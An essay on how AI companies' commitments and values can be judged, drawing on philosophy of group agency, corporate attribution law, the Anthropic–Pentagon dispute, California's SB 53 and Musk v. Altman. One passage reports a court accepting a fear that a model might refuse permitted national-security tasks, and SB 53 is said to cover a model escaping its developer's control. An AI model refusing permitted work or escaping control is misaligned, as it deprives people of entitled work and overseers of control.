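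Much of what AI companies call commitments is in documents they can change on their own, as Anthropic did when it dropped a pledge to pause. On Gilbert's account, such a document by itself records a decision made in public, though it may still create duties of another kind. She imagines regularly giving food to a homeless person without ever promising or deciding to continue. The person now relies on the food, which may be a moral reason to keep giving it. Customers who built their products around a published assurance are in a similar position.

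How far a commitment binds a company also depends on the terms for ending it. If Patty runs into Fred on Fifth Avenue and they agree to walk together for as long as it suits them both, Fred has no complaint when Patty stops. A clause that lets a company amend its policy at any time works the same way, so a reader has reason to check for one before relying on the rest of the policy.

Gilbert's theory fits two people walking together better than a company with thousands of staff. She allows people to agree in advance that one of them will decide for all, and one could say that employees agree to this when they take the job. But many employees have expressed readiness to do little more than work for a salary. *Shared Intention Is Not Joint Commitment* (Kopec and Miller, 2018) offers counterexamples to her claim that sharing an intention amounts to being jointly committed. Even if the counterexamples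 succeed, her account of agreements could survive, and a customer needs that part of the theory because it explains why only the customer can release the company from its commitment.

### The company's own point of view

Values need a different theory, since a company can have them without owing anything to anyone. The philosopher Carol Rovane calls the standpoint from which someone deliberates a "rational point of view". It consists of a connected set of positions about what is true and what matters. Kendy Hess applies the idea to companies and calls these positions "commitments". This is a weaker sense of the word than the one used here, because a company's belief that a product will sell doesn't give anyone grounds for complaint.

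*Corporate Crocodile Tears?* (Björnsson and Hess, 2017) describes an invented chemicals manufacturer called Acme. Acme holds that new products are a good way to raise profits, and it aims to be both profitable and environmentally responsible. Its directors work out from these positions that it should make steel additives, preferably without harming the environment. They can do this without any personal opinion about steel or the environment, much as a lawyer can work out a client's best course without sharing the client's tastes.

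Björnsson and Hess would expect Acme to weaken its environmental goal if clean production proved very expensive. If customers liked clean production, the goal would probably become more central. Acme's concern for the environment can be real and still rank below profit. So we need to know what an AI company ranks above safety as well as whether it values safety, and a list of values on a website almost never shows how they rank.

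A company's point of view can outlast the people who formed it. Hess (2014), in *The free will of corporations (and other collectives)*, remarks that new chief executives do change things, but gradually and after much negotiation with the company's existing positions and structures. That is a generalisation about large organisations, and a founder who controls most of the votes could be an exception. Hess also distinguishes what an employee has discovered from what the company has. If an employee notices that a process is doing damage and takes no action, the employee has learned something but the company hasn't. By the same reasoning, a tester at an AI company who finds a dangerous fault and records it only in a private notebook has not yet given the company anything to act on.

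### Whether the company can answer a complaint

Acme's point of view might leave no room for anyone else's claims, so Morrison, Mota and Wilhelm, in *Relationships, Authority, and Reasons*, start from outside the company, with the people who get angry at it. They open with David Dao, a 69-year-old doctor who was seriously injured in April 2017 when he was forcibly removed from a United Airlines flight. The airline first tried to blame him, which caused further outrage. People were treating United as something that owed Dao an answer.

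Morrison and colleagues call their account second-personal, because it concerns what one party can claim from another by addressing it as "you". They draw on the philosophers P. F. Strawson and Stephen Darwall to set three conditions for a company to be a moral agent:

- *Attitude*: other people can feel resentment, indignation and the like towards the company itself.
- *Address*: by expressing those attitudes to it, they can start a dialogue.
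- *Authority*: the company can recognise others as sources of moral reasons, consider its own conduct from their standpoint, and respond by justifying itself or by admitting fault, making amends and changing.

The second condition is the easiest for an outsider to check. You can complain to a person almost anywhere, but you can complain to a company only through a forum, such as a contact form, social media or a court. Everyone, or someone representing them, must have access to at least one forum, and a formal process must carry what people say there into the company's decisions. Hiring somebody to read complaints on Twitter is not enough if that person has no duty to pass them on. Whether an AI company's page for reporting dangerous answers meets this condition depends on where the reports go.

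The third condition is harder to meet and to observe. Morrison and colleagues imagine a charity, ImpactCo, which runs good schools in poor countries and will do anything to protect its ability to operate. It learns that a member of staff has sexually abused pupils. It weighs justice for the children against the donations it would lose, judges that discovery is unlikely, and covers up the crime. ImpactCo can reason, choose and stick to its choices, so it passes French's test and List and Pettit's. But it treats the victims only as a threat to its income, never as people with a claim on it.

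A company like ImpactCo can keep some commitments. It will pay its suppliers, because they would sue if it didn't. It is less likely to keep a promise that is vague, or one whose breach would hurt people with little power, because it doesn't expect to be held to account. Promises about AI safety are often vague, and the people an unsafe model might harm are often not customers.

Morrison and colleagues do not claim that any actual company meets all three conditions. They suggest looking at the reasons a company gives for its actions. A company that always appeals to profit either cannot recognise other people's authority or is choosing to ignore it. They consider a company's daily operations better evidence, though expensive to collect, because stated reasons can be insincere.

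### The objection that nothing is felt

Someone who cares about a promise usually feels guilty about breaking it. A company has no feelings apart from those of its members, so perhaps it can't care about anything. Björnsson and Hess reply by listing what guilt does and trying to find each item in Acme.

In their story, a competitor called B-Corp accuses Acme's new production line of polluting a river. A quick internal investigation suggests the accusation may be true, and the board votes unanimously that Acme is responsible. Acme reprimands the managers who designed the line, hires consultants to find out what went wrong, donates to environmental causes and begins the long and costly process of dealing with the pollution. Over time its staff become more careful, some without noticing. All of this could happen even if every employee privately thought Acme was innocent. When the consultants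 later conclude that B-Corp polluted the river itself, Acme takes back its apologies and goes on the attack, which Björnsson and Hess count as the corporate equivalent of indignation.

They argue that feelings matter to moral agency because of their function. Guilt keeps a person's attention on the wrong and motivates them to put it right, even without fear of punishment. Policies, assigned tasks, training and promotions can do the same for a company. Similarly, they say that to care about something, a company must be able to notice when it is at stake, respond to it for reasons other than advantage, and re-examine its priorities when it has responded badly.

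The story is less convincing on the middle requirement. Acme acts after a public outcry and publicises its donations, so concern for its image would explain its behaviour equally well, as it would Microsoft's withdrawal of Tay. Björnsson and Hess answer that Acme may believe that anyone who does harm owes compensation, even if it first adopted that position for the sake of its image, and that human guilt may have equally self-interested origins. That is a fair reply about what is possible, but it doesn't help an outsider tell whether Acme holds this belief or is only protecting its image.

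Amy Sepinwall and David Shoemaker, two philosophers whom Morrison and colleagues discuss, think that guilt or remorse has to be felt. For Sepinwall, people blame in order to make the wrongdoer feel the discomfort of guilt. Shoemaker holds that angry blame seeks remorse, which he defines as a painful understanding of what one did from the victim's point of view. Björnsson and Hess point out that a company trying to change its values conflicts with its own habits and earlier plans, which is disruptive and unwelcome enough to stand in for pain. Morrison and colleagues add that nobody can inspect another person's remorse either, so one has to rely on credible signals from people as well as companies.

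Björnsson and Hess conclude that if a company can have beliefs and desires of its own, it can also have something that functions like guilt. A reader who finds corporate guilt absurd may therefore doubt that companies believe anything. This dispute matters little to a customer choosing a supplier, because a company that reliably noticed harm, repaired it unprompted and changed its ways would be a good one to deal with whether or not it felt anything. A person the company has already harmed may also want it to feel guilt.

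### An apology seventy years later

In *Corporations, Moral Agency, and Reactive Attitudes*, LeBar (2019) uses a 2015 apology by Mitsubishi to test theories of corporate agency. James Murphy was an American prisoner of war whom Mitsubishi put to work in its Osarizawa copper mine in Japan in 1944 and 1945. The prisoners had two hours of heat a day, and many died of pneumonia. In July 2015, seven Mitsubishi executives met Murphy privately in Los Angeles, apologised for specific wrongs, including withholding food, water and medical care, and bowed to him from the waist. Murphy said he had not expected so much feeling. Six years earlier, Japan's ambassador had offered a general apology to many people at once, and a number of former prisoners, including Murphy, had turned their backs and walked out.

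The executives had joined Mitsubishi long after the war and had done nothing to Murphy, so their words would have been very odd as personal confessions. The apology makes sense only if the wrong belonged to the company and stayed with it while the entire staff changed. LeBar suggests that the executives' remorse counted as Mitsubishi's because its formal governance had authorised them to express it. This extends French's idea that a company's rules can make its officers' acts the company's own.

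LeBar also uses the case to argue against Björnsson and Hess. A press release containing the same admissions presumably would not have satisfied Murphy, who needed people in front of him who felt something. LeBar infers that a company can be a full member of the moral community only with the help of living people who have the relevant feelings on its behalf. The case better supports the narrower claim that some victims will accept an apology only from a person. It leaves open whether a company without such people would lack moral standing or merely be bad at apologising.

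Mitsubishi's conduct offers some encouragement to someone relying on a company's promise, because it shows that a company can still answer for something after everyone involved has gone. A chief executive's personal assurance doesn't offer that. But Mitsubishi showed little willingness to act on its responsibility. It took seventy years to apologise, by which time few of the victims were alive, and it agreed to do so only if it could be sure in advance that Murphy would accept. On the second-personal account, it owed him an answer whether or not he accepted it.

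### Saying what nobody believes

The ambassador's apology also raises the possibility that an organisation can say something nobody in it means. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey holds that groups make assertions of their own, usually through a spokesperson with the authority to speak for them. If an AI company's authorised spokesperson announces that its model is safe, the company has asserted it, even if no employee believes it.

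Lackey thinks that a group lies when it states what it believes to be false and intends to deceive, so whether the company is lying depends on what it believes. On one popular view, close to Gilbert's, a group believes whatever its members jointly agree to let stand as its position. In a post for Oxford University Press, Lackey gives the example of a philosophy department whose members all agree to let it stand as the department's opinion that Jane Smith is the best candidate for admission. On this view, the department believes she is the best candidate even though no member does.

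Lackey objects to the view that joint agreement is enough for group belief, using a slightly fictionalised case about the tobacco company Philip Morris. The company knows of massive scientific evidence that smoking is addictive and harmful, but its board agrees to adopt the position that it is neither, and the company tells the public so. If joint agreement were enough for belief, Philip Morris would be sincerely stating what it believed, yet almost everyone would call the statement a lie. Dunn explains in *The Epistemology of Groups*, a review of Lackey's 2021 book of the same name, that the possibility of such lies is Lackey's starting point for a theory of group belief.

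On Lackey's theory, a group believes something if a significant share of its operative members believe it and their grounds fit together. Operative members are, roughly, those whose role gives them a say in the matter. If an AI company passed a resolution that a model was safe while the people responsible for the decision thought otherwise, the resolution would not make the company sincere. Those people's test reports and messages would be evidence of its insincerity. Lackey's theory conflicts with those of Hess and of List and Pettit, which allow a company to hold a view that its members reject. Her theory seems better for detecting lies, though theirs may be better for predicting what a company will do after it makes an official decision.

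A company can make a commitment that nobody in it intends to keep. If an authorised officer promises a customer that the company will withdraw a dangerous model, and nobody there means to do it, the promise is deceitful but the company is still committed to the customer. Sincerity matters more for a stated value, because "we care about safety" gives the listener only information about the company, which is false if the statement is insincere.

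### Stated values and employees' experience

Two large studies suggest that such information is usually of little use. *The Value of Corporate Culture* (Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales, 2015) examined the websites of the large American companies in the S&P 500 and found that 85 per cent had a section on corporate culture. Innovation was the most common value, followed by integrity and respect. The study found no relation between whether a company advertised a value and how well it performed.

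The researchers also used surveys in which employees judged whether their managers' actions matched their words and whether management was honest and ethical. Companies that scored well on these questions tended to be more productive and more profitable, whereas what companies said on their websites showed no such relationship. This does not prove that integrity causes success. Employees may think better of their managers when business is good, and the companies had volunteered for the surveys hoping to be listed as good employers.

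Donald Sull, Stefano Turconi and Charles Sull made the more direct comparison in *When It Comes to Culture, Does Your Company Walk the Talk?* (2020). They studied nearly 700 large companies, more than 80 per cent of which had published official values, and measured how favourably employees wrote about each value in Glassdoor reviews. Across nine common values, the correlations between official emphasis and employees' assessments were all very weak, and four were negative. People who write reviews are not a random sample of staff, and a company may list a value because it knows it is weak there. Even so, readers can infer almost nothing about a company's integrity from the fact that it lists integrity as a value. Neither study covered AI safety specifically, but there is no obvious reason to expect it to be an exception.

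### Signs that a value is real

Better evidence comes from what a company has done when the value conflicted with its other interests. The first sign is an option the company rejected because of the value. If a company says it values safety but can't name a product, customer or launch date that it gave up or changed as a result, the value may never have affected a decision. Internal records are the best evidence of such choices, but a dated public announcement is useful if the company made it before events forced the decision.

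The sacrifice should also have been large enough that a company without the value would probably have chosen differently. Its size is what the company gave up minus whatever it gained from the same decision, such as good publicity or easier recruitment.

Every organisation of any size sometimes falls short of its values, so how a company handles its breaches is often more revealing than its successes. A company that holds a value will have some way of noticing breaches, will admit them to the people affected, and will change something in response. If a company's own reports show no breaches, that may only mean that nobody was checking.

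Finally, the value should outlast whoever introduced it. This takes years to observe and may be impossible to observe in a young company. A partial substitute is whether people other than the founder invoke the value when they disagree with a plan, and whether they ever win.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense is an unusually clear test of whether a company will keep a commitment when doing so harms it. According to Anthropic's court petition, as described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the department began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government. That September, it insisted on access to the model for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all its restrictions except the two on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

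The two sides could not agree, and in March 2026 the Pentagon, which had signed a $200 million contract with Anthropic in July 2025, designated the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic was reportedly the first American company to receive this label, which is more often associated with foreign adversaries. Thubron reported in *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon* that contractors now have to certify that they do not use Anthropic's models in work tied to the military.

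The government argues that the armed forces cannot depend on a supplier who might decide which lawful operations its product will support. A federal appeals court in Washington accepted a version of this argument by two votes to one on 25 September. Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) quotes the majority opinion, in which Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude's design. The altered model might then refuse national-security tasks that the department considered necessary and permitted under its contract. The majority read the statute as applying to what Anthropic does, regardless of its reasons. It also rejected the company's claim that the designation was retaliation for its views on AI safety.

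A California judge had ruled differently in August, striking down a parallel designation under another statute for violating Anthropic's right to free speech. On 13 October Anthropic asked the Washington court to reconsider, arguing that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could be used against any government contractor. The September ruling was still in force in mid-November.

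CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports Anthropic's statement that the blacklisting that followed its refusal has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Anthropic had a reason to stress its losses in court, but the appeals judges had accepted in the spring that it would probably suffer some irreparable harm, mainly financial. The company may have won some goodwill from other customers and its staff, and it may not have foreseen the designation when it first refused. Still, it held to the two limits after it knew the penalty. A company that cared only about revenue could easily have given way, particularly as it had already given up its other restrictions. In its case, the government also assumes that Anthropic might act on its limits even against a powerful customer.

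This is good evidence that Anthropic valued those two limits in 2026 and ranked them above the restrictions it traded away. It is weaker evidence of a commitment. Anthropic had set the limits as conditions for the Pentagon, which was eager to be rid of them and would not have complained if Anthropic had given way. The people the limits might protect were not parties to the contract. Dario Amodei, who publicly refused to back down, is still the chief executive, so nobody yet knows whether the limits would survive a successor.

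## How the law decides what a company knew, intended or promised

Many crimes and civil wrongs depend on what the wrongdoer knew or intended. Companies can commit most of them, so courts and legislatures have made rules about whose knowledge or intention counts as the company's. Justice James Edelman of the High Court of Australia called the idea of a company "doing something" a heuristic that helps people understand those rules. A court can therefore find that a company knew its model was dangerous without deciding whether companies have minds, the question on which Pettit and Velasquez disagree. But the finding holds only for the rule the court is applying, so the same company may have known of a danger for the purposes of a negligence claim but not a fraud charge.

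Suppose an AI company sells a chatbot for health questions. An engineer reading its logs finds that it sometimes recommends dangerous doses of common medicines, and that several users have followed the advice and been hospitalized. She reports this to the manager of the health product, one of five the company sells. A launch is three weeks away, and he files her report without answering it. The directors hear nothing, and the chatbot stays on sale. Whether the law treats the company as having known about the danger depends on which rule applies.

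### Employees and their employer

The oldest and broadest rule is vicarious liability, which makes an employer answerable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work. The term has covered more than one idea, and Bant (2025), in *Rethinking Corporate Groups*, describes how two Australian judges recently separated them. Sometimes the employee's act counts as the company's own, while in other cases the wrong remains the employee's but the company has to pay for it. Only the first idea supports a claim about what the company itself did.

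American federal courts apply a similar rule to crime. In *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), managers at a railway had paid illegal rebates on shipments of sugar. The railway objected that a fine would punish innocent shareholders. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction and the statute that treated the managers' acts as the railway's own. Today a company can be guilty of a crime committed by even a junior employee, if the employee was doing their job and meant at least partly to benefit the company.

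American agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, generally treats what an employee knows as the employer's knowledge if it is material to the employee's duties. Finding faults is part of the engineer's job, so in a civil claim a court would probably treat the company as having known about the fault from the day she did. This rule is stricter than Hess's view that a company has not yet discovered a fault recorded only in a tester's private notebook. Without the stricter rule, a company could protect itself by discouraging its testers from writing things down.

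### The directing mind

English criminal law took a much narrower approach. A Tesco supermarket advertised washing powder at a reduced price, but a shop assistant put out full-price packets after the cheap ones ran out, and the store manager did not notice. Prosecutors charged the company with giving a misleading price. The statute allowed a defence if Tesco had taken proper care and "another person" was at fault. In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1971), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the manager of one of Tesco's several hundred shops counted as "another person", so Tesco was not guilty.

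According to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Corporate Prosecutions*, guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, the *Tesco* test is whether the people concerned "are entrusted with the exercise of the powers of the company". The people who make up this "directing mind and will" are usually directors, but a title alone is not enough. In 2018 the High Court refused to let prosecutors proceed with a case against Barclays over how it raised money from Qatar in 2008. The chief executive and finance director had taken part in the deals, but they were not the bank's directing mind for that purpose because the board had kept the final say. The cases against individual executives also failed.

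This makes a large company harder to convict than a small one. The owner of a corner shop knows what is on the shelves, but the directors of a big AI developer will not have read most of its test reports.

*Meridian Global Funds Management Asia v Securities Commission* (1995) loosened the rule. Meridian's chief investment officer and a colleague secretly used funds under its management to buy 49 per cent of a New Zealand company. New Zealand law required anyone who knew they held a large stake to disclose it promptly. Meridian's board did not know about the purchase, but the Privy Council, the London court that then heard appeals from New Zealand, held that Meridian itself knew about the stake.

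Lord Hoffmann, who gave the judgment in *Meridian*, asked whose knowledge the statute was meant to count. Its purpose was quick disclosure, so the knowledge that counted had to be that of the person who made the investment. Otherwise, companies would benefit from having boards that paid as little attention as possible. His reasoning fits AI companies well. If a statute required developers to report dangerous faults within days, it would make little sense for the deadline to run only from the directors' next meeting. However, English criminal courts made less use of *Meridian* than they might have, and the directing-mind test remained the ordinary rule for crimes until Parliament largely replaced it.

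### Britain's senior managers

Parliament first did this for economic crimes such as fraud, bribery and money laundering. The government's *Factsheet* (2023) on the bill says the aim was to fit the law to large companies with complex structures. For offences committed from 26 December 2023, a company was guilty if a "senior manager" committed the crime while acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority.

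Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 has since replaced that version and extended the test to every criminal offence. The section came into force on 29 June 2026 (Osborne Clarke, *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability*, 2026). Conduct before that date still falls under the earlier rules.

A senior manager is someone who plays a significant role in deciding how to run the whole or a substantial part of the organisation's activities, or in running them. Influence matters more than job title. Slaughter and May's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) suggests that the definition could include regional managers, heads of divisions and senior project managers. The law firm also notes that a company cannot defend itself by showing that it had good compliance procedures. Unlike in the United States, prosecutors need not show that the manager meant to benefit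 the company, so it could in principle be guilty of a fraud against itself.

Nobody yet knows how far courts will take this test. By May 2026, prosecutors had brought no cases under the 2023 version. The test makes a company guilty of a senior manager's crime, so it applies only if the manager has committed one. It does not treat everything the manager knows as the company's knowledge.

Some newer British offences do not require attribution. For example, a large organisation is guilty of failing to prevent fraud if someone working on its behalf commits a fraud to benefit it, even if the organisation knew nothing about it. The organisation has a defence if it can show that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud.

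### Adding up what employees know

All these rules require one person with the relevant knowledge, and a big company may not have one. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer had withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash on 31 occasions, each time by presenting several cheques at once, each for less than $10,000. Banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000, and this bank did not report these. It argued that no single employee had both known enough about the withdrawals and understood that the bank had to report them.

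The trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what all its employees knew, and a federal appeals court approved that instruction. The court reasoned that companies divide knowledge into compartments and should not escape a duty by doing so.

This "collective knowledge" doctrine is narrower than it looks. The crime also had to be wilful, and for that the appeals court relied on evidence that the bank had been flagrantly indifferent to its reporting duties, rather than inferring a guilty intention from the combined knowledge of innocent employees. Other American courts have been wary of the doctrine. In a 2010 case about false claims for government money, the federal appeals court in Washington rejected an instruction that would have let jurors find a guilty state of mind by combining what different employees innocently knew.

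That caution seems right for serious fraud, where the wrong is somebody's dishonesty. It is less persuasive for a duty to report, because a company that has all the relevant information can usually arrange for someone to put it together.

### Culture and systems

Under Australia's federal Criminal Code, a company can also be at fault if its corporate culture "directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to non-compliance" with the law, or if it failed to maintain a culture that required compliance. The culture may be that of the whole company or only of the part where the offence took place. A directors' resolution to obey the law therefore does not protect the company if everyone in the sales department knows to ignore it.

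Prosecutors have rarely used these provisions, so there is no case comparable to *Tesco*. One difficulty is proving a company's culture to the standard of a criminal trial. Bant and Faugno note in *Corporate Culture and Systems Intentionality* that the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, studied the Australian approach closely but left it out of the options it gave the British government.

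The Commission also left out Systems Intentionality, a newer proposal by Elise Bant, a law professor at the University of Western Australia. Bant argues that because companies have no natural minds, they pursue their purposes by adopting systems of conduct, which include policies, routines and software. These systems both reveal and embody the company's intentions. One can also presume that the company knows a system's essential features, because a system does not work repeatedly by chance.

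Bant illustrates this with a cook who claims to be following a classic cake recipe but produces pancakes. What the cook actually did looks like a pancake recipe, and under Bant's proposal the cook must prove that someone left out a step by mistake. If pancakes come out every week and the cook changes nothing, the claim of a mistake becomes hard to believe. It makes no difference if an assistant who beat the eggs thought they were making something else.

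The High Court of Australia considered this reasoning in 2024 in a case about Captain Cook College, which sold online vocational courses. The government paid each student's fee directly to the College, and a student still enrolled on a certain date early in the course then owed the government the fee plus 20 per cent. Recruiting agents supplied more than 90 per cent of students and earned commission when a student stayed enrolled past that date. Some agents signed up people who did not realise they were taking on a debt, or who lacked the skills for the course.

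The College had two safeguards. Its staff telephoned applicants to check that they understood the cost, and it withdrew students it could not reach before the date their debt arose. In May 2015, about half of the online students recruited by agents were leaving before that date, mostly because the College could not reach them and withdrew them. Enrolments were falling, and in September the College replaced its telephone check with a call that the agent placed and sat in on, and stopped withdrawing students it could not reach. It had good reason to know what would happen, because at a partner's online campus with no such withdrawals, 85 per cent of the students who passed the date had never logged in to the learning system.

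The judges held that the College's system was unconscionable under consumer law, according to the High Court of Australia's summary, *Wills v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024). The penalty was 30 million Australian dollars, according to *$30 million penalty for VET ‘rort’* (Shin, Serrano and Keeves, 2025).

The College had argued that it never intended its agents to misbehave. Two judges responded by examining its system. Justice Michelle Gordon, citing Bant, wrote that "[c]orporations 'think' and act through systems." She listed the kinds of evidence that can reveal a system, including scripts, pay and promotion criteria, complaint procedures and the default settings of automated programs.

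Justice Edelman, who also cited List and Pettit's *Group Agency*, distinguished intending a result from merely foreseeing it. A company intends any result it chooses as an end or as a means, whether or not it likes that result. The College's plan for raising profits worked by keeping unsuitable students enrolled, so the College intended to keep them enrolled even though it did not want them for their own sake. The regulator did not have to identify an individual who had made that choice.

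The two judges differ on what makes a system the company's own. Edelman required that somebody had built it with the authority of senior people, while Gordon accepted that a system can develop organically as a practice. Bant prefers Gordon's version, because Edelman's could let a company disown a long-standing bad practice by saying that senior officers had not noticed it. The choice between the two versions could decide a case against a company whose staff have got used to ignoring safety reports.

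Pursuit's *The game is up for corporate fraudsters* predicted that the ruling would extend to almost every kind of corporate wrongdoing, including wrongdoing through AI, which goes further than the judgment does. The statute expressly covers "a system of conduct", so the case is weaker authority for statutes without those words. Bant herself considers it only arguable that two more judges, Steward and Beech-Jones, endorsed Gordon's analysis. Cheong, in *Corporate Systems Liability and English Attribution Doctrine*, is more confident that they did and argues that English courts have been moving the same way in cases about parent companies. The ruling has been extended at least once since, in April 2026, when a judge of the Supreme Court of Victoria approved Bant's approach for proving a public body's state of mind, according to the University of Western Australia's *Totoev Pty Ltd v Melbourne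 Water Corporation* (2026).

### The shelved report under each rule

On the facts about the health chatbot, the rules give these answers.

| Rule | Who or what matters | Result for the company |
|---|---|---|
| American agency law, in civil cases | Any employee, on matters material to the job | It knew when the engineer did |
| American employer liability, in criminal cases | An employee who commits a crime at work, partly for the company's benefit | Guilty only if the manager's conduct was a crime |
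| Directing mind (*Tesco*) | Directors and those with full discretion from the board | It did not know |
| *Meridian* | Whoever the particular statute is aimed at | It probably knew, if the statute required quick reports of dangerous faults |
| UK senior manager test | Someone running a substantial part of the business who commits an offence | The manager probably qualifies, but needs to have committed an offence |
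| Collective knowledge | All employees together | It knew, though the engineer's knowledge would do |
| Australian corporate culture | Attitudes and practices in the company or the relevant part of it | At fault if it tolerated unlawful conduct of this kind |
| Systems Intentionality | How the company normally handles such reports | One lost report proves little |

Several of these answers would change if the facts were slightly different. Suppose the engineer had seen only the bad doses, and a colleague in customer support had seen only the complaints from people in hospital. Neither would know that the chatbot was injuring people. The company would clearly count as knowing it only under the collective knowledge doctrine, although a court could still find the company negligent for keeping the two pieces of information apart.

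Or suppose the manager tells a hospital that the chatbot has no known faults, to keep it as a customer. That could well be fraud. The company would probably escape conviction under *Tesco* because he isn't a director, but it would be guilty under the senior manager test if he counted as a senior manager, even though the board would have strongly disapproved.

The systems approach depends on the company's habits. If managers whose bonuses depend on launch dates decide which safety reports get passed on, and reports regularly disappear just before a launch, the disappearances begin to look like part of the design. The company may then have chosen not to let bad news delay a product, but it still may not have intended the injuries. The College made its extra money from students it should have withdrawn, while this company makes its money from launching on time, which the injuries don't help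 it do. Under Edelman's definition, the injuries would be a foreseen side effect. A chatbot that earned more when people used it more compulsively would be closer to the College's case.

A journalist who writes that "the company knew" should therefore say who knew. "An engineer reported the fault in March and her manager did not pass it on" is true under every rule in the table.

### When a public statement binds

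Contract law is less concerned with what a company privately meant. In *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Company* (1893), the maker of a device for warding off influenza had advertised a £100 reward to anyone who caught the disease after using it as directed, and said it had deposited £1,000 with a bank to show its sincerity. Louisa Carlill used the device, caught influenza and claimed the money. The company's lawyers called the advertisement a "mere puff", a boast that no sensible person would take literally. The Court of Appeal disagreed, because the terms were definite and the deposit showed that the company meant readers to take them seriously.

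An AI company's safety policy rarely resembles that advertisement. It usually offers nothing in return for a particular act by the reader, and the company often reserves the right to change it. The customer's contract may also disclaim any assurance that is not in it. American courts sometimes enforce a promise without a bargain if the company should have expected someone to rely on it, someone did, and not enforcing it would be unjust. This resembles Gilbert's example of the person who has come to depend on regular gifts of food. But the promise has to be clear, and it may not be reasonable to rely on a document that the company can amend at any time.

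A hospital that wants a company to promise to withdraw a faulty model should have the promise written into its contract, with a definition of the fault and a deadline. It should also check who signs, because a company is bound by people it has given authority and by people it has led others to believe have authority. These may well include a sales director, but almost certainly not an engineer chatting at a conference.

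Consumer protection law also covers statements that are not contractual promises. The Federal Trade Commission Act lets the American regulator act against claims that are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The regulator doesn't have to prove intent to deceive, so it mostly avoids the question of whose intent counts as the company's. In 2014 the messaging company Snapchat settled charges that it had told users their messages would disappear for good, although recipients had several ways to keep them. The regulator could bring a similar case against an AI company that announces it tests every model for dangerous medical advice before release but doesn't. For a first violation, it usually obtains an order to stop rather than a fine.

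Investors have a different remedy, a securities fraud suit, which is harder to win. Under American law, they must show that the company knowingly or recklessly misled them about something important. Many courts look for that state of mind in the officials who made or approved the statement, so what the engineer knew might not help the investors.

Shareholders who sue over a company's stated values must also show that the statements were more than vague promotion, which lawyers call puffery. Hewlett-Packard's chief executive, Mark Hurd, publicly promoted the company's code of ethics and resigned in 2010 after an investigation found that he had broken it. Shareholders sued, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2017 that the code was aspirational. It described how the company hoped people would behave, so his misconduct did not make it false. In 2018, a New York judge let a claim against Signet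 Jewelers go ahead. Signet's code stated that it based employment decisions solely on merit, but shareholders alleged that managers demanded sex in return for advancement. The judge treated the statement as a description of the company's actual practices. Signet later settled the case for $240 million.

By the same reasoning, "we care deeply about safety" is almost certainly too vague to support a lawsuit, but an investor could prove false a claim such as "we have withheld every model that failed our biosecurity test." Statements about the future fall in between. American law gives them extra protection if the company identifies them as forecasts or plans and warns of the particular things that could go wrong. Australian law treats them as misleading if the company lacked reasonable grounds for them when it made them, which can be difficult to prove. Barry Nilsson's *Santos clears the air*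 reports that in February 2026 Australia's Federal Court dismissed a shareholder group's claim that the oil and gas producer Santos had misled people about its climate plans.

These rules give companies a reason to be vague. If a company publishes exact conditions for withdrawing a model, customers, regulators and shareholders can hold it to them, while a rival that says it "strives for the highest standards" takes almost no legal risk.

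California has partly corrected this for the largest AI developers. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. The strictest requirements apply to companies that develop the most powerful models and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. A company that breaks its own framework, or makes a materially false statement about complying with it, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A false statement is excused if it was reasonable and made in good faith.

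The state can therefore enforce the company's published policy, whether or not anybody relied on it. But only California's attorney general can sue for the penalty, and $1 million is at most 0.2 per cent of such a company's annual revenue. The company also writes the framework and can amend it, provided it publishes significant changes and its reasons within 30 days. The framework must address catastrophic risks, such as a model helping with biological weapons or escaping its developer's control. The health chatbot's bad doses would probably fall outside that requirement.

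### The promise in Musk v. Altman

The best-known attempt to hold an AI company to a promise in court failed before the jury considered the promise itself. Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and gave it $38 million in its early years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* puts the figure at about $44 million. Musk alleged that he had given the money to a nonprofit that would develop AI for the benefit of humanity, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, had turned it into a business for private gain.

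By the time of the trial, Musk had two main claims. The first was breach of charitable trust, which rests on the rule that people who accept money for a particular charitable purpose must use it for that purpose. The second was unjust enrichment, the claim that the defendants had gained something they could not fairly keep. Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits* reports that he wanted $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and the reversal of OpenAI's 2025 restructuring.

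At a hearing in January 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers said there was plenty of evidence that OpenAI's leaders had given assurances about keeping the nonprofit structure. The case went to trial to determine whether those assurances created a trust and whether OpenAI had broken it.

The jury in Oakland, California, heard three weeks of testimony, including on the board's attempt to fire Altman in 2023 and Brockman's personal journal. On 18 May, it decided unanimously in less than two hours that Musk had sued too late. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) explains that the jurors stopped at the first question on the verdict form. Their verdict was only advisory, but the judge accepted it the same day. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that both claims were "dismissed as untimely".

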